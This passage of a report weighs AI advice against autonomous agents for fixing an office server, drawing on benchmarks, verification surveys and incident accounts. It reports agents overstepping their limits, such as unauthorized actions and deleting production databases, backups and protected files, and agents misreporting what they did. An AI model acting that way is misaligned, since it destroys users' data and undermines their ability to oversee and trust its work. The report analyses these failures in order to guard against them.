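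Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The students agreed with each other only moderately. Each feature, such as reversibility, appeared in only three families of scenarios, and something else also changed in 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility. The tools kept no lasting state, and two models didn't complete all their runs. The scenarios were invented, so the rates don't carry over to real servers. The direction of the main result is more convincing because it was the same for all ten models.

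*AuthorizationBench* (2026), a related anonymous paper, tested how often agents act without permission. According to Pochampally's summary, it used 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their authority. Across four models and several set-ups, agents took unauthorized actions in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. This happened more often under ordinary pressure than when someone had planted malicious instructions, and less often when agents asked the user first. Since the tasks come from cases that had already gone wrong, everyday rates are probably lower.

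If the agent asks the employee about only one wrong step in ten, she can catch at most one in ten. Even if she catches 60% of those, d for the whole arrangement is 0.06. In the firewall example, the expected loss rises back to 94 euros, not counting the cost of checking.

Clear rules help models a lot in deciding whether to act or ask. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled the question, their accuracy was between 97.3% and 100%, and the few errors were all unnecessary questions. So the employee would do better to tell an agent to ask before it deletes anything than to rely on its sense of what is risky.

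But a rule about permission works only if the agent has its facts right. The developer in September had told the agent to leave the original files alone, but the agent deleted them through links it mistook for ordinary folders. On 28 July the agent used a live database as if it were disposable. An agent that has misidentified what it is about to change has no reason to ask the employee first, even though that is when the employee most needs to be asked.

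### Objections to preferring advice

An agent can read the server's logs, whereas an assistant has only the employee's description of the fault, so the agent's p may be lower. If p is 0.02 instead of 0.05, letting the agent change the firewall unchecked has an expected loss of 40 euros, slightly less than the 45 euros for well-checked advice.

This is a good argument for giving an AI system more information, which can be done without letting it change anything. A read-only agent could inspect the logs and leave the decision to the employee. With p at 0.02 and the same good check, the cost falls to 21 euros. She may catch fewer mistakes if she sees only the agent's summary, but even with d at 0.2 the cost is 37 euros. An agent may also have access to the facts and not use them. In both July cases, the agent had access to the live database's address and used the database anyway.

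The employee may also make mistakes when carrying out the steps, such as mistyping a command, skipping a line or running the right command on the wrong server. If such mistakes add one percentage point to the chance of a 2,000-euro loss, the cost of advice rises by 20 euros, from 45 to 65. That is still less than 100 euros, but more than the 40 euros for the well-informed agent. Copying commands prevents most typing errors, and a mistyped command usually just produces an error message. Working on the wrong server is more dangerous, but agents made much the same mistake twice in July.

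It can be hard to separate a person's mistakes from an agent's. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the developer Alexey Grigorev wanted to move a website to Amazon's cloud and have it share a setup with another site. Claude advised against this, but he overruled it. He was using Terraform, a tool that builds or removes whole server setups from a written description, and he forgot to supply the file listing what already existed, so Claude created duplicates.

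Grigorev found the file and gave it to Claude, expecting it to continue removing the duplicates. Instead, Claude followed the file and ran a command that destroyed both sites, two and a half years of records, and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support team helped restore the data within about a day.

The AI agent gave Grigorev good advice, and he rejected it. He might have avoided the problem by letting the agent decide the set-up. But the agent also ran the destructive command, and he would have had a chance to stop it if he had been running the commands himself. He concluded that he had relied too much on the agent. He now reviews every plan and carries out destructive steps himself, and he has added deletion protection and regular tests of his backups.

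A more serious objection is that backups and other technical safeguards may reduce L by more than a human check reduces the chance of a mistake. If a good backup cuts the loss from 2,000 euros to 200, an unchecked step has an expected loss of only 10 euros, while checked advice without the backup costs 45. Adding a good check to the backup brings the 10 euros down to 9, which is hardly worth the employee's attention. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), draws similar lessons from the case of 28 July. He recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and dry runs, along with confirmation before any command that deletes data or changes a database's structure.

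For data that the office can restore, the objection is right. The employee should make a backup before she worries about how carefully she reads each command. But a backup can't recall an email or take back customer records that a stranger has copied through an open firewall. A backup also has to survive the accident, and Grigorev's snapshots disappeared along with the database they were supposed to protect. Somebody also has to set up narrow permissions, and nobody in this office is a specialist. The safeguards that limit an agent's mistakes would also protect the employee when she follows bad advice herself.

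Checking also takes time, and people often delegate to save time. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) opens with a Reddit user who watches over most of an agent's actions and finds that this takes several times longer than doing the job alone. The paper draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI and sorts the complaints into 23 kinds of failure, such as agents exceeding their authority, misreporting what they had done, or using up time and money without making progress.

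Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that complaints on Reddit can't show how common a failure is, because people post about unusual and annoying experiences. They therefore also showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than did those who only thought it plausible.

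These are opinions about agents, not measurements of how often people catch mistakes. If they are accurate, though, the formula overstates how much human checking helps. Suppose that half of the wrong steps cost 100 euros each and the employee catches 90% of them, while the other half cost 3,900 euros each and she catches 30%. The averages are still 2,000 euros for L and 0.6 for d, but the expected cost with checking is 73.50 euros instead of 45, because most of the mistakes she catches are the 100-euro ones.

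The complaint about babysitting also applies more to supervising an agent than to using a short list. Someone who watches an agent has to follow steps she didn't choose, at a speed she didn't set. The employee with a list of three causes and three tests has much less to read. But she has to do the work herself, and a fair comparison would count that time against advice. For a job with fifty harmless steps, that time could easily outweigh everything else in the formula.

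### An automated checklist in the cockpit

Pilots have tried a checklist in which automation carries out the safer steps and people do the rest. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) built it at Delft University of Technology and describe it in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*. They based it on the Boeing 787's electronic checklist, on which pilots move the switches and the aircraft senses whether many of the steps are complete. In the new version, the pilot pressed a button and the automation moved those switches. It also did calculations and waited for timers.

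Linskens and colleagues left some steps to the pilot, including irreversible actions, switches under a protective guard, and steps that normally need both pilots' spoken agreement. In terms of the formula, they kept the human effort only where L was high. The pilot also decided when to start the automation and could stop it at any time.

Twelve airline pilots completed the experiment in a simulated cockpit, six with each version. They dealt with an electrical failure that set off twelve checklists and a hydraulic leak with one main checklist. The table gives median times in seconds. Checklist time excludes time between checklists, and decision time is how long the pilots took to choose an airport.

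| | Ordinary checklist | Automated checklist | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical failure, checklist time | 728.8 | 500.7 | 0.033 |
| Hydraulic leak, checklist time | 322.1 | 187.0 | 0.046 |
| Electrical failure, decision time | 474.7 | 233.2 | 0.046 |
| Hydraulic leak, decision time | 328.6 | 157.7 | 0.046 |

With automation, checklist time fell by 31.3% for the electrical failure and 42.0% for the leak. Total time also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. The pilots reported no significant difference in workload, although the researchers had expected automation to reduce it. Situation awareness, meaning how well the pilots felt they understood what was going on, did not differ significantly either. Its median was lower with automation in both failures, and six pilots per group are too few to rule out a real decline. The pilots using the ordinary checklist also had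 more experience, averaging 10,150 flight hours compared with 6,800 for those using the automated one.

The result supports letting automation carry out a checklist whose content is already reliable. Every step came from the aircraft's official handbook, and sensors could confirm that each switch had moved. The office has no such handbook, and its list may name the wrong service. Linskens and colleagues measured the time that automation saves. They did not plant wrong steps, measure how many mistakes a pilot would catch, or study automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking at other evidence.

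All twelve pilots did miss one mistake. After the electrical failure, the checklist told them to land at the nearest suitable airport. The nearest airport offered only a type of approach that some airlines don't allow with that failure. None of the pilots considered whether they could still use that approach, including those whose own airline would have forbidden it, and nine of the twelve diverted there. They were more attentive to the automation itself, and all those who used it wanted to see more of what it had done.

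## How reliable AI answers are in technical configuration work

Unlike the Delft pilots' checklist, the employee's isn't based on an official handbook, so she needs a rough idea of p, the chance that a suggested step is wrong. In 2026 tests, the best model at suggesting software to install got fewer than 4% of the names wrong, while the best at repairing badly broken networks failed to finish the job about three times out of four. Most of this difference comes from how hard the task is, and some from what information the model can access before it answers.

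### Why configuration is a hard case

Configuration means choosing the settings that determine how a program behaves, such as which folder holds the website and who may see it. The names of these settings change between versions. In Apache 2.2, the line "Allow from all" opened a site to everyone, but since version 2.4 the line has been "Require all granted". Models train on both old and new web guides, so they may suggest the old line. If the employee pastes it into a newer Apache, the web service may not start.

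The right value for a setting often depends on files on other machines, so a line can look correct and still fail. For example, two routers, the devices that pass traffic between networks, can link two organizations only if each router's file contains the other organization's network number. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* that models usually repaired a network better when given all of its files than when given only the faulty ones, even though the full set contained far more irrelevant text. The faults in their test were small, changing 0.44% of the lines on average, but in the worst case half of the network's required behaviour changed.

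A setting can be valid and still wrong. Apache's command for checking a configuration file prints "Syntax OK" if the program can read the file, even when the file points to the folder with last year's website. A firewall rule that blocks every visitor is also valid.

Some mistakes show up only later. On many Linux servers, a firewall rule that someone types in disappears at the next restart unless they save it. A mistake in the automatic renewal of a certificate causes no trouble until the certificate expires. By then the employee has little reason to suspect a repair she made weeks ago.

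### Six kinds of error

The most obvious error is an option or package that doesn't exist. A package is ready-made software that a single command downloads and installs. Ember, a toolkit for building websites, comes as one main package, but models also suggest installing "@ember/service", which is only a part of that package. Churilov (2026) suspects in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that the models apply a naming convention too broadly.

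AI advice may also be meant for another version of the software, like the old Apache line, or for a similar system. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to combine several routes into one under RIP, an old protocol that routers use to exchange information about which networks they can reach. RIP has its own command for this, but the agent used a workaround from two newer protocols. The combined route never appeared, and the extra commands disturbed settings that the task required.

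Commands with correct syntax can have the wrong effect. In *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, Politis (2026) showed three free chatbots a diagram of two connected networks with three routers each and asked for the commands to configure all six. In Google Gemini's answer, each network's border router sent its own network's routes to the other network but didn't pass the routes it received to the routers behind it. The two border routers could reach everything, but the other four lacked four of the six routes they needed. Testing only the border routers would not have revealed the fault.

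An insecure shortcut brings the site back by removing a protection. Suppose the assistant suggests switching off the firewall as a test. If the firewall was the cause, the site returns at once, and the employee may well leave the firewall off. Her server is then open to everyone, though nothing on the screen looks wrong.

Instructions can also be correct for a fault that the server doesn't have. The assistant might accurately explain how to renew a certificate when the actual problem is a firewall rule that blocks visitors. The site would still be unreachable after the employee renewed the certificate.

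Finally, an assistant may go along with a mistaken guess. If the employee writes "Our certificate has expired, how do I renew it?" without checking the expiry date, the obvious answer is a set of renewal steps. If she had described only the symptom, she might have received three possible causes to test. Training on people's ratings may make this worse, since people like to hear that they are right.

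### Answers from memory

An assistant that can't search the web or see the server has only its training and the user's description to work from. In this situation, the error rate for package names is fairly low. In April 2026 Churilov gave each of five models about 40,000 programming questions and collected the packages that their answers installed or imported. In November he looked up the names in the live Python and JavaScript registries, the public catalogues that install commands download from. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. These rates are close to the one in twenty assumed for p in the earlier firewall example, but they cover only one kind of error.

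Spracklen and colleagues, whose questions Churilov reused, tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% and the open models, which anyone can download and run, invented 21.7%. Commercial models have hardly improved since. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in Churilov's test, invented 4.8%.

An invented package name is usually harmless because the install command fails, but it becomes dangerous if someone registers a malicious package under that name. Within about six months, real packages existed under 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malware since removed from the registries.

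Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct names as invented, and fixing this lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. The corrected rates may be too low, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them.

Writing a whole configuration is harder than naming a package. In Politis's test, the commands from OpenAI's ChatGPT produced a fully working network. Those from Mistral's Le Chat left every router missing five of its six routes and used network numbers that didn't match the diagram. The test covered one small network and one answer from each chatbot, which is too little to estimate an error rate, but it suggests that the choice of free chatbot could matter a lot to a small office.

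Larger tests exist for infrastructure code, which cloud providers use to build servers, networks and permissions. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 on 153 scenarios. Only 30.2% of Claude 3.5's code and 26.8% of Claude 3.7's deployed at the first attempt. When the researchers fed the errors back to the models, for up to 25 rounds, both reached 98%. These models are several generations old, and current ones would presumably do better at the first attempt.

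*Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) also reports that the code matched the user's intent and met security requirements far less often than it deployed, a result that may hold for longer. In IaC-Eval, an earlier test, many scripts had correct syntax but built the wrong thing. This makes sense, because feedback from a failed deployment can correct only the mistakes that make a deployment fail, and an insecure shortcut doesn't. Someone who keeps pasting error messages into a chat until the errors stop is relying on much the same feedback.

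### Answers with the files at hand

Documents can prevent some of these errors. The manual for the installed version shows which options exist, and a package registry shows which packages exist. Churilov didn't test models that look names up, but he thinks looking them up could eliminate invented names. The model also needs the server's own configuration files, because a manual can't show how that server is set up.

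Protogeros and colleagues at ETH Zürich tested what models can do with a full set of files. Their benchmark, Cornetto, contains 231 broken network configurations with one to eight faults each, in simulated networks of 20 to 754 devices. Each model received a map of the network, a list of what no longer worked and the configuration files, which averaged about 16,000 lines per network. It had to name the faulty routers, explain the faults and write a repair. The researchers then simulated the repaired network and compared its behaviour with that of the original.

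GPT-5.2 did best of the nine models, completely repairing 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything else. Partial repairs were much more common, and its average score for restored behaviour was 57.8%. Its explanations of the faults scored 76.8%, so it seems to have been better at diagnosis than at repair. But three other AI models graded those explanations, and their grades are weaker evidence than a simulation.

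Some repairs caused new problems. These made up 8.6% of all the problems the researchers counted before and after GPT-5.2's repairs, but only 3.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, which completely repaired almost as many networks (24.3%). A model that restores more is therefore not necessarily safer to follow.

The office's problem is far smaller than these, with one server and probably one fault. But unlike the researchers, the employee can't give the assistant a complete list of what no longer works.

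### Answers with access to the machine

An agent can read a file, try a change, look at the result and correct its mistakes. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by testing four models on Cornetto's 231 networks, once with everything in a single prompt and once as agents that opened and edited files step by step. Working in steps improved the repairs by 12% on average and reduced new damage by 17%. The weaker models gained most, and one restored seven times as much as it had with a single prompt.

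The agents edited copies of the files, so this benefit did not require permission to change a live network. In a further test, GPT-5 mini could check its work in a simulation before submitting it. New damage fell from 4.4% to 1.3%, but the score for restored behaviour also fell, from 45.2% to 40.8%. Asadli and colleagues think the extra checks made the model more cautious.

The software that runs a model can matter as much as the model. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (Frigo, Saladino and colleagues, 2026) reports 24,000 runs of network administration tasks with ten models and four ways of organizing the work. The best arrangement raised one fairly small open model's accuracy from 43% to 88%.

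In NetConfArena, Liu and colleagues let agents configure emulated routers that run the same software as real ones. They gave the agents up to 20 turns for each of 480 tasks, then ran tests the agents had not seen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 85.2% of the tasks in its better setting, while Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a local machine, passed 4.6% in its worse setting. The DeepSeek agents spent more than half of their actions checking the state of the network, whereas the smallest model put much more of its effort into making changes.

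The employee mainly wants to find a cause, and AI scores lower on that task. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses 59 incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. An agent gets the saved logs, alerts and settings from an incident and must name the cause. In one incident, a network rule blocked the part of a website that visitors see, much like the third cause on the employee's list. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% when the benchmark launched in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

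ITBench-AA gives an agent zero on an incident if it misses any of the true causes. If the agent names them all, its score is the share of its answers that are true causes, so one right answer and two wrong ones score 33%. These percentages are therefore not shares of incidents solved. The employee's list would get the same 33% if the firewall was the cause, even though three short tests would have led her to the fault. A troubleshooting checklist is supposed to include possible causes that turn out to be wrong, but ITBench-AA penalizes them.

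Longer investigations didn't produce better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigate too much tend to list symptoms alongside the cause. A person who then repairs a symptom, even correctly, has not fixed the cause.

A model can also name the right cause without confirming it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays 754 faults on two test systems, and the best accuracy among eleven models was 78% on one and 68% on the other. In about a third of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. OpenRCA is an older test in which a model searches large volumes of logs and measurements to find which component is faulty, why, and when the fault began. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*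 (2026) reports consistently low accuracy on it, and *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models score well below half. In OpenRCA's successor, many correct answers also lacked support in the evidence. A lucky guess is still useful to the employee if it comes with a test and she runs it.

Less public evidence exists for cases where an employee can give the model only a written description of the fault. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) point out in *CloudIR-Bench* that earlier studies of this kind relied on private company data, which outsiders can't check. They assembled a public collection from incident reports by Microsoft, Google, Atlassian and GitHub. The engineers wrote these reports after solving the problem, with hindsight that an employee whose site is down doesn't have, so Tran and colleagues had to remove sentences that gave away the cause.

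Agents score higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than on these tests of diagnosis. They complete its 89 tasks by typing commands, and the tasks include system administration, programming, data processing, model training and security. In September 2026, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* listed GPT-6 Astra first, with 87.4%. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard in July, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% when run in OpenAI's agent program and 78.2% in a different one. Each score covers all 89 tasks, so the rate for system administration alone may be higher or lower.

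| Test | What the model could use | What counted as right | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churilov, April 2026 | Its training | The package exists | 96.4% of mentions (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Protogeros and colleagues, April 2026 | All configuration files | Everything restored, nothing else broken | 25.5% (GPT-5.2) |
| Liu and colleagues, August 2026 | Emulated routers | The network passes every hidden test | 85.2% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
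| Snorkel AI, September 2026 | A command line on a test machine | The result passes the task's tests | 87.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Saved records of an incident | All true causes, with a lower score for extra ones | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The tasks differ too much for these scores to show how much access to a machine improves success. The difference between 25% and 85%, for example, can't be attributed to access alone. The studies by Asadli and Frigo are better evidence because they kept the tasks the same and changed how the models worked.

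### How errors add up in a list

Call an item right if its command works on this server and does what the list promises. Suppose that each item is right with probability q, and that the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one item has no bearing on the others. The chance that all n items are right is then

qⁿ

| Chance that each item is right | All 3 items right | All 12 items right |
|---|---|---|
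| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

If each item has a 95% chance of being correct, a list of twelve has about a 54% chance of containing no errors. For nine out of ten such lists to be error-free, each item would need to be correct more than 99% of the time.

NetConfArena reports a similar gap. In one setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed an average of 91.4% of the tests in each task but passed all of them in only 65.6% of the tasks. Someone who hears that a model is "over 90% accurate" could easily expect it to complete more tasks than that.

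In practice, errors are often not independent. If the assistant takes "not answering" to mean that the site is slow, it may produce twelve sensible but useless items about speed. Suppose such misreadings spoil every item in 4% of lists, and independent errors bring the total to 5% wrong items, as before. About 85% of lists are then flawless instead of 54%, because the errors are concentrated in a few very bad lists.

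Four fifths of the 5% of items that are wrong come from misread symptoms. So if the first item turns out to be wrong, there is an 80% chance that the other eleven are wrong too, and the employee would do better to describe the fault again than to continue down the list. The 4% of items that are wrong because of misread symptoms is an invented figure, but failures do seem to come in groups. IBM Research and UC Berkeley's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* classified the failures in 310 ITBench runs. Even Gemini 3 Flash, whose failures the paper calls clean, averaged 2.6 kinds of failure per run.

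The 0.54 figure matters most for a repair in twelve steps, where each step builds on the last and one mistake can ruin the result, but the items on a troubleshooting checklist are alternatives. If the firewall is the cause, the employee loses a few minutes on a useless certificate test and can still find the fault with the third item. As long as the true cause is on the list, finding it depends mostly on whether the test for that cause works. The chance that it works is 95% in this example, whether the list has three items or twelve.

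A bad item can do more than waste the time spent on it if the test changes something, as the dry run did when it restarted the web service, or gives a misleading result, as a status command does with the wrong service name. After a misleading result, the employee may spend the afternoon reinstalling a program that was already running.

### Whether stated doubt shows which items to check

The employee could save time by focusing on the items the assistant marks as uncertain, if its confidence ratings are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often its answers are right. For example, if it marks ten items as 80% certain, about eight of them should be right.

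*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest recent evidence. It uses 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics to test both what models know and whether they recognize gaps in their knowledge. A model gains points for a right answer, loses points for a wrong one, and scores zero for declining to answer. The overall scale runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero.

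Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In a spring 2026 table from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, which means it still gave a wrong answer to about one in six of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. In a later table from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate at 1%. It almost always declines when it can't give the right answer, and it presumably declines to answer most questions. A checklist from such a model would give the employee few false items but also few useful ones.

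NetConfArena provides evidence closer to configuration work, because each agent had to decide when a task was finished and submit it. About 4% of the work DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted in its better setting was wrong, compared with about 51% for Qwen3-32B with its extra reasoning step switched on. How far a person can rely on an agent's judgment that a task is finished therefore depends heavily on the model.

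The absence of such a declaration was less informative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of turns before submitting in 23.5% of its runs, and about half of those networks were correct. These agents could also run tests before they decided, whereas a chat assistant has no test results to base its confidence on unless the employee pastes them in.

Both kinds of evidence concern whole questions or tasks, so neither shows whether a checklist item marked "probably" is more likely to be wrong than one without the word. It still makes sense to check an item early if the AI expresses doubt about it, but a confident tone is a poor reason to skip one, since the Qwen agent submitted its failures as finished work just as it did its successes.

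### What the scores leave out about one server

Benchmarks contain mistakes, so a low score may partly reflect errors in the benchmark. Snorkel AI reports that version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench corrected 28 of its 89 tasks. In some, the instructions didn't match the tests. Others depended on outside software that had since changed, or allowed too little computing power for a valid solution to finish. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks and repaired 19. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found that only 59% of IaC-Eval's reference solutions passed a standard check of whether the planned changes were valid.

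Scores can also be too high, especially when a test gives partial credit. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), an agent that did nothing scored above zero on 65 of 136 deployment tasks and earned three quarters of the marks on 20 of them. Tests may also miss damage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network could pass all of NetConfArena's tests even if the agent had broken a connection that no test covered. The office has connections like that too, such as the one to the accounts program on the same server.

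Researchers also choose tasks that will separate good models from bad ones. Protogeros and colleagues cite Cornetto's small number of trivial tasks as a strength, and two tasks were removed from Terminal-Bench because the latest models always solved them. A 75% failure rate on Cornetto is therefore weak evidence about simple questions such as how to restart Apache, which current models probably answer correctly almost every time.

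These tests also give the models unusually good information. Cornetto provides an accurate list of symptoms, and NetConfArena states exactly what the finished network should do. Neither includes a user with a wrong theory about the certificate, so their scores don't count errors that come from agreeing with the user. They also don't test what happens when the employee doesn't think to mention a clue.

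Finally, the figures go out of date quickly. Companies had released newer models than GPT-5.2 before Protogeros and colleagues published their results, and the best score on ITBench-AA rose by nine percentage points in six months. Also, if the employee's server still runs a version of Apache from several years ago, a model that scores well on fresh test machines may give her a configuration line that her version doesn't recognize.

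## How users verify AI suggestions

An Apache configuration line for the wrong version looks just as good as the right one, so the employee can't find the bad items on her list by reading it carefully. She has to verify them, which means testing each suggestion against something other than the answer that contains it, before or just after acting on it. Loading the home page after a repair counts as verification, but rereading the assistant's explanation doesn't, however convincing it is.

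In surveys, people who use AI for technical work say they are wary and do a good deal of checking. Records of their behavior show much less checking, but those records miss a lot.

### What people say they do

The surveys cover programmers, who mostly use AI for different tasks than the employee does. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) summarizes answers from more than 30,000 people surveyed by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of those who develop with AI, 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on.

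In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 14,304 people answered a question about how far they trust AI output at work. The largest group, 48.0%, chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16.3% trust it only for low-risk tasks, and the same share trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 6.6% trust it for important decisions too, while 12.3% don't trust it for most tasks.

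Stack Overflow counts more than 87% of respondents as having some degree of trust in AI and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison isn't fair, because the answer options changed and the total now includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. The 48% said when they would trust the result, so their answers don't show that they verify anything.

Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers about checking AI-written code. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese news report, 96% did not fully trust the code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it, which means recording it as part of the project. Thirty-eight percent found it harder to review than code written by people. Sonar benefits from the impression that programmers check too little, though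 the 48% figure isn't implausible.

A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, had more encouraging results. Antipov reports that 82% of its 377 respondents said staff still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand. But 58% understood only the general idea of the code and not its details, and 11% mainly checked that it ran and passed automatic tests. The manual reviews evidently ranged from reading every line to glancing at the result.

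Checking AI output takes time. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers, and 58% spend more time reviewing AI output, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report. Antipov also describes a smaller survey in which 67% spent more time checking and 52% spent more time fixing mistakes. These figures don't measure how many mistakes the reviewers caught. Many companies couldn't tell either, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their company tracked defects found after release.

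The people who answer such surveys may not be typical. Anyone can take part in Stack Overflow's survey, which the company promotes mainly through its own website, blog and email list (Our World in Data, 2026). According to Waters's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), highly engaged users were more likely to see the 2025 edition and respond. People who spend time on a site where strangers correct each other's code may well check AI suggestions more than an office employee would.

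### What researchers have seen them do

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs that users checked Claude's responses in 9,830 conversations from one week in January, all with several exchanges. Another Claude model classified each conversation by whether the user had shown any of 11 behaviours.

| Behaviour | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| User refines the work over several messages | 85.7% |
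| User notices that Claude may lack some context | 20.3% |
| User questions reasoning that doesn't hold up | 15.8% |
| User checks facts that matter | 8.7% |

People checked Claude's work less when it had produced something that looked finished, such as a neat script for repairing a web server. In conversations where Claude produced code, a document or something similar, 5.5% of users checked facts, compared with 9.2% in other conversations. These users were also less likely to question Claude's reasoning, although they gave more detailed instructions at the start.

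Anthropic's possible explanations are that people think a polished result doesn't need checking, that they ask for such products when accuracy matters less, as with the look of a web page, or that they test the product somewhere else. Because of this last possibility, the 8.7% is a poor estimate of how often people verify. If the employee runs a status command, sees that the service has stopped, restarts it and closes the chat, she has verified the suggestion well, but the conversation doesn't show it.

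Users who kept refining their work questioned the AI's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for those who didn't. Anthropic recommends staying in the conversation partly for this reason, but acknowledges that the figures show only a correlation. Someone with a difficult problem has more reason both to write again and to doubt the answer.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, watched 15 people from fields including finance, botany and computer science use an AI agent for two data analysis tasks each, such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription. Three participants largely trusted what the agent produced, eight skimmed it and looked closer at selected parts, and four examined the details carefully. The three who largely trusted the agent completed five of their six tasks correctly, and the four who checked carefully completed seven of their eight.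 These are far too few tasks to tell whether careful checking improved the results.

One of the eight described skimming first and checking properly only if something looked off. That is a sensible way to save time, but it catches only mistakes that are noticeable at a glance. Chen and colleagues rarely saw the agents make syntax errors or crash. More usually, the agents produced a result that appeared complete but rested on a questionable assumption or badly processed data.

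### Eight checks, ranked by independence

A check is useful if its result would be different when the answer is wrong. This is less likely when the check relies on the same sources as the answer. A second reply from the same model relies on the same training and the same employee's description of the fault, while checking in a customer's browser relies on neither. The table lists checks from least to most independent, with rough guesses of their costs for a small office.

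| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | Errors that vary between answers | Errors the model makes every time | Under a minute |
| Ask another model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors from training text that both models share | A few minutes |
| Follow the answer's citations | Invented pages, and claims the page doesn't support | Pages about another version or system | A few minutes |
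| Read the official documentation for the installed version | Options that don't exist or have changed | Correct instructions for the wrong fault | Perhaps half an hour for a beginner |
| Run a syntax check | Typing errors and unknown settings | Valid settings with the wrong effect | Seconds |
| Do a dry run | Changes nobody expected, if the tool can predict them | Effects outside the tool | A minute or two |
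| Try it on a copy | Crashes and wrong effects, before visitors notice | Differences between the copy and the real server | Hours the first time |
| Measure the result after the change | Any failure that the measurement covers | Side effects nobody measures, and later failures | A minute, plus any harm before the change is undone |

An independent check isn't necessarily thorough. The installed program does its own syntax check, so an outdated web guide can't affect the result, but the check shows only whether the program can read the file. A second model might catch almost any kind of mistake, but it is less reliable.

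Asking the same model again can expose a mistake only if the model doesn't repeat it. Spracklen and colleagues tested this in their study of invented package names, using 500 questions that had already led a model to invent one. They asked each question ten more times. In 43% of cases the invented name came back every time, so asking again would not have exposed it. In 39% it never came back. An employee who gets two different answers knows that at least one is wrong, but two matching answers are only weak evidence that they are right.

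If she asks "Are you sure?" in the same conversation, the model continues from text that includes its first answer, which can lead it to defend that answer or to change it just because she expressed doubt. Asking in a new conversation avoids this. She can also ask about one detail instead of requesting another list. When Spracklen and colleagues asked models whether a given package was real, three of the four they tested were right more than 75% of the time. That is accurate enough to flag suspicious items, but not to confirm that an item is correct.

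A second model helps more, though less than users might expect, because models learn from many of the same web pages and can pick up the same errors. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 400. If they share half their errors, both are wrong in about one case in 40. And if the employee has misdescribed the fault, she will probably give both models the same wrong description.

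In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their companies had AI agents check code that the same systems had written. Antipov points out that a model can overlook its own mistakes when it rereads the code, especially hidden logic errors and security weaknesses. The surveys don't report what share of mistakes these checks catch, so it isn't clear from them how often this happens.

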